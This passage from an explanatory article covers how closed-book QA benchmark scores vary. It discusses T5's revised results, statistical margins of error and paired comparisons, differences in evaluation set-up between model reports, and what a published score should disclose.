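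| Model and fine-tuning | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, all training questions | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 (Wikipedia test) |
| T5-11B, about 90% of them | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 (development) |
| T5.1.1-XXL, all training questions | 37.9 | 43.5 | 61.6 (Wikipedia test) |
| T5.1.1-XXL, about 90% of them | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 (development) |

On Natural Questions and WebQuestions, the test questions stayed the same, and the change in fine-tuning made a difference of 0.7 to 3.9 points. On TriviaQA, the test questions also changed, and the models with the higher scores had also trained on the development questions. If fine-tuning mattered about as much on TriviaQA as on the other two sets, most of the 9.5-point gap for T5-11B comes from the change in test questions.

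The revision changed some rankings. GPT-3's few-shot score of 41.5 on WebQuestions is below T5-11B's earlier score and above its later one. On TriviaQA, the earlier version compared T5's 60.5 on the Wikipedia test questions with the 57.9 that Karpukhin and colleagues' retrieval system scored on the development questions. Its abstract claimed that T5 outperformed retrieval systems on both WebQuestions and TriviaQA. In the final version, T5-11B trails Karpukhin and colleagues' system on both datasets, with 51.0 against 57.9 on TriviaQA, and the abstract says only that T5 "performs competitively".

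Both sets of scores are still in circulation. Google's *t5-small-ssm-nq*, a model page on Hugging Face, lists the 36.6.

The earlier runs may also explain the paper's corrected accuracy of 57.8%, which is too high to have come from any score in the final version. A starting score of 36.6 gives 57.6%.

### How much is chance?

Even with identical questions and settings, a small lead may be luck, because a different selection of questions could have favoured the other model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

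$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, in either direction.

| Score | Number of questions | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,610 (NQ-Open) | 1.6 |
| 85% | 11,313 (TriviaQA) | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1,000 (SimpleQA Verified) | 3.1 |
| 75% | 301 (the sample that Kamalloo and colleagues marked by hand) | 4.9 |

A test needs four times as many questions to halve its margin of error. Adding questions doesn't reduce systematic errors, such as those from a scoring rule that rejects correct answers.

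The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is larger than for either score alone. If we have only the two scores, we find the standard error of the difference by adding the squares of their standard errors and taking the square root. Suppose model A answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 470. The 95% margin for the difference is then 4.4 points, so A's 3-point lead could easily be chance.

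We can do better if we know which questions each model got right. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in the selection affects both scores equally and cancels out. As with InstructGPT's two runs, only the questions on which the models differ matter. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone on *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

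$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If A alone is right on 90 questions and B alone on 60, the margin falls to 2.4 points, which is less than A's 3-point lead. If the counts are 215 and 185, the lead is the same, but the margin is 3.9 points, so the lead could again be due to chance.

On SimpleQA Verified, o3 answered seven more questions correctly than GPT-5. That lead would exceed the paired margin only if the two models scored differently on fewer than 13 of the 1,000 questions. This is very unlikely for two models that each got about half of them wrong, so the result doesn't show that o3 knows more.

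Miller recommends that developers publish paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation between the models' scores. If both models have the same standard error and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.)

The simple formula for the standard error gives too low a figure when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The original SimpleQA probably has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a model that has learned a list of Colombian municipalities may correctly answer many of the 119 questions about their founding dates.

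Testers can reduce the error by having a model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In an example of Miller's, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Averaging four answers per question then halves the variance, which would cut the margin of error for a score of 50% on 1,000 questions from 3.1 to 2.2 points. Greedy decoding makes the answers repeatable but doesn't reduce this margin. In the same example, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance is as large as with one randomly sampled answer per question.

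### The same model under different conditions

Scores for the same model also vary with the test set-up. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey that retested many open models, gives LLaMA-7B a few-shot score of 62.4 on TriviaQA. Meta's own scores for the model ranged from 50.0 with no demonstrations to 57.6 with 64 demonstrations. The survey's score is almost as high as the 63.1 that Meta reported for LLaMA-13B with five demonstrations, so changing the set-up had about the same effect as nearly doubling the model's size. The difference could come from the prompt, the rule for extracting answers or the version of TriviaQA.

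In the same survey, PandaLM-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further to judge other models' answers, scored 0.00 on TriviaQA. It is very unlikely to have lost all its knowledge, because it scored slightly higher than LLaMA-7B on an easy science exam (69.5 against 67.3). Most likely, the scoring program couldn't match the form of its answers. BELLE-7B's score of 3.0 on TriviaQA may have the same cause, though that model also did worse than LLaMA-7B on most of the other tests.

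A test reported as a measure of knowledge may not be closed-book. *Llama 2* (2023) reports its TriviaQA scores under "world knowledge", and the caption mentions exact match and the filtered development set but not whether the models were given text to read. According to *Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral's evaluation differs from Meta's in that Mistral does not provide Wikipedia text on TriviaQA. This suggests that Meta did provide it, in which case the Llama 2 scores partly measure reading comprehension. Mistral avoided the problem by retesting the Llama models in its own set-up.

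Researchers also choose the scoring rule to suit their research question. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* requires an exact match because it studies how well a model learns a task, including the expected style of answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) asks for a single word or phrase, applies exact match, and has GPT-4o judge every answer that fails. Both rules are reasonable, but the second gives a higher TriviaQA score whenever GPT-4o accepts an answer that exact match rejected.

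One solution is for everyone to use the same set-up. *OLMES* (2024) is an open standard that specifies how to format questions, which demonstrations to use, how to pose the task, and how to adjust the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Any two scores obtained this way are meant to be directly comparable. The 2024 version covered multiple-choice tests but not yet tasks with written answers. A closed-book version would also have to specify the extraction rule, the normaliser and the answer key.

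Even when two models are given the same prompt, exact match could reject more of one model's correct answers than the other's, because the prompt may suit one model better.

### What model reports disclose

DeepSeek tested all three base models in its V4 report with the same internal software and settings, so comparisons among them are much safer than comparisons with other companies' scores. The table below lists what DeepSeek states alongside those scores and what Meta stated about LLaMA three years earlier.

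| | LLaMA, 2023 | DeepSeek-V4 base models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,610 for Natural Questions; "filtered" development set for TriviaQA | Names of the benchmarks |
| Number of demonstrations | 0, 1, 5 and 64 | 5 for TriviaQA, 25 for SimpleQA Verified |
| Prompt | Opening line and a full one-shot example | Not stated |
| Decoding | Greedy | Not stated |
| Extraction rule | First line break, final dot or comma | Not stated |
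| Scoring | Exact match, with the normaliser described | "EM" |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Not stated, but gaps of up to 0.3 points count as equal |

Meta's description is short, but another researcher could use it to come close to repeating the test. Researchers can download DeepSeek's models and test them, but they would have to guess the missing settings. If their score differed from DeepSeek's by a few points, they would find it hard to say why.

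DeepSeek's 0.3-point threshold is far too small for tests of this size. On SimpleQA Verified, 0.3 points is three of the 1,000 questions. A test would need more than 100,000 questions for a score of 50% to have a margin of 0.3 points. DeepSeek's rule counts V4-Flash's 1.8-point lead over V3.2 on this test as a real difference, but by the paired formula, the lead would exceed the margin only if the two models differed on no more than 84 questions. V4-Pro's 25-point lead over V4-Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

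In its later report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek claims improvements of "5%–10%" over V4-Pro's base model on held-out evaluations. The introduction doesn't name these tests or specify whether the figures are percentages or points. The report's appendix on evaluation details covers the software that runs the model as an agent, the effect of reasoning effort with different agent software, and detailed results on reasoning tests. It doesn't cover closed-book questions, probably because the report focuses on agents. Readers therefore have less information for comparing V4.1-Flash's score of 42.3 on SimpleQA Verified with scores from elsewhere.

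### What a score should state

For others to compare a closed-book score with their own, its publisher should state:

- the version of the benchmark, the part used (such as development or test) and the number of questions;
- the exact model, any fine-tuning on questions from the same source, and how the tested copy was selected;
- the full prompt, including the demonstrations and any instruction to guess or abstain;
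- the decoding method, the thinking effort and the number of answers per question;
- the extraction rule and normaliser, or the grader model and its prompt;
- the name and version of the testing toolkit;
- the standard error and, for a comparison of two models, the paired difference;
- where to find the model's answers, so that others can score them again under a different rule.
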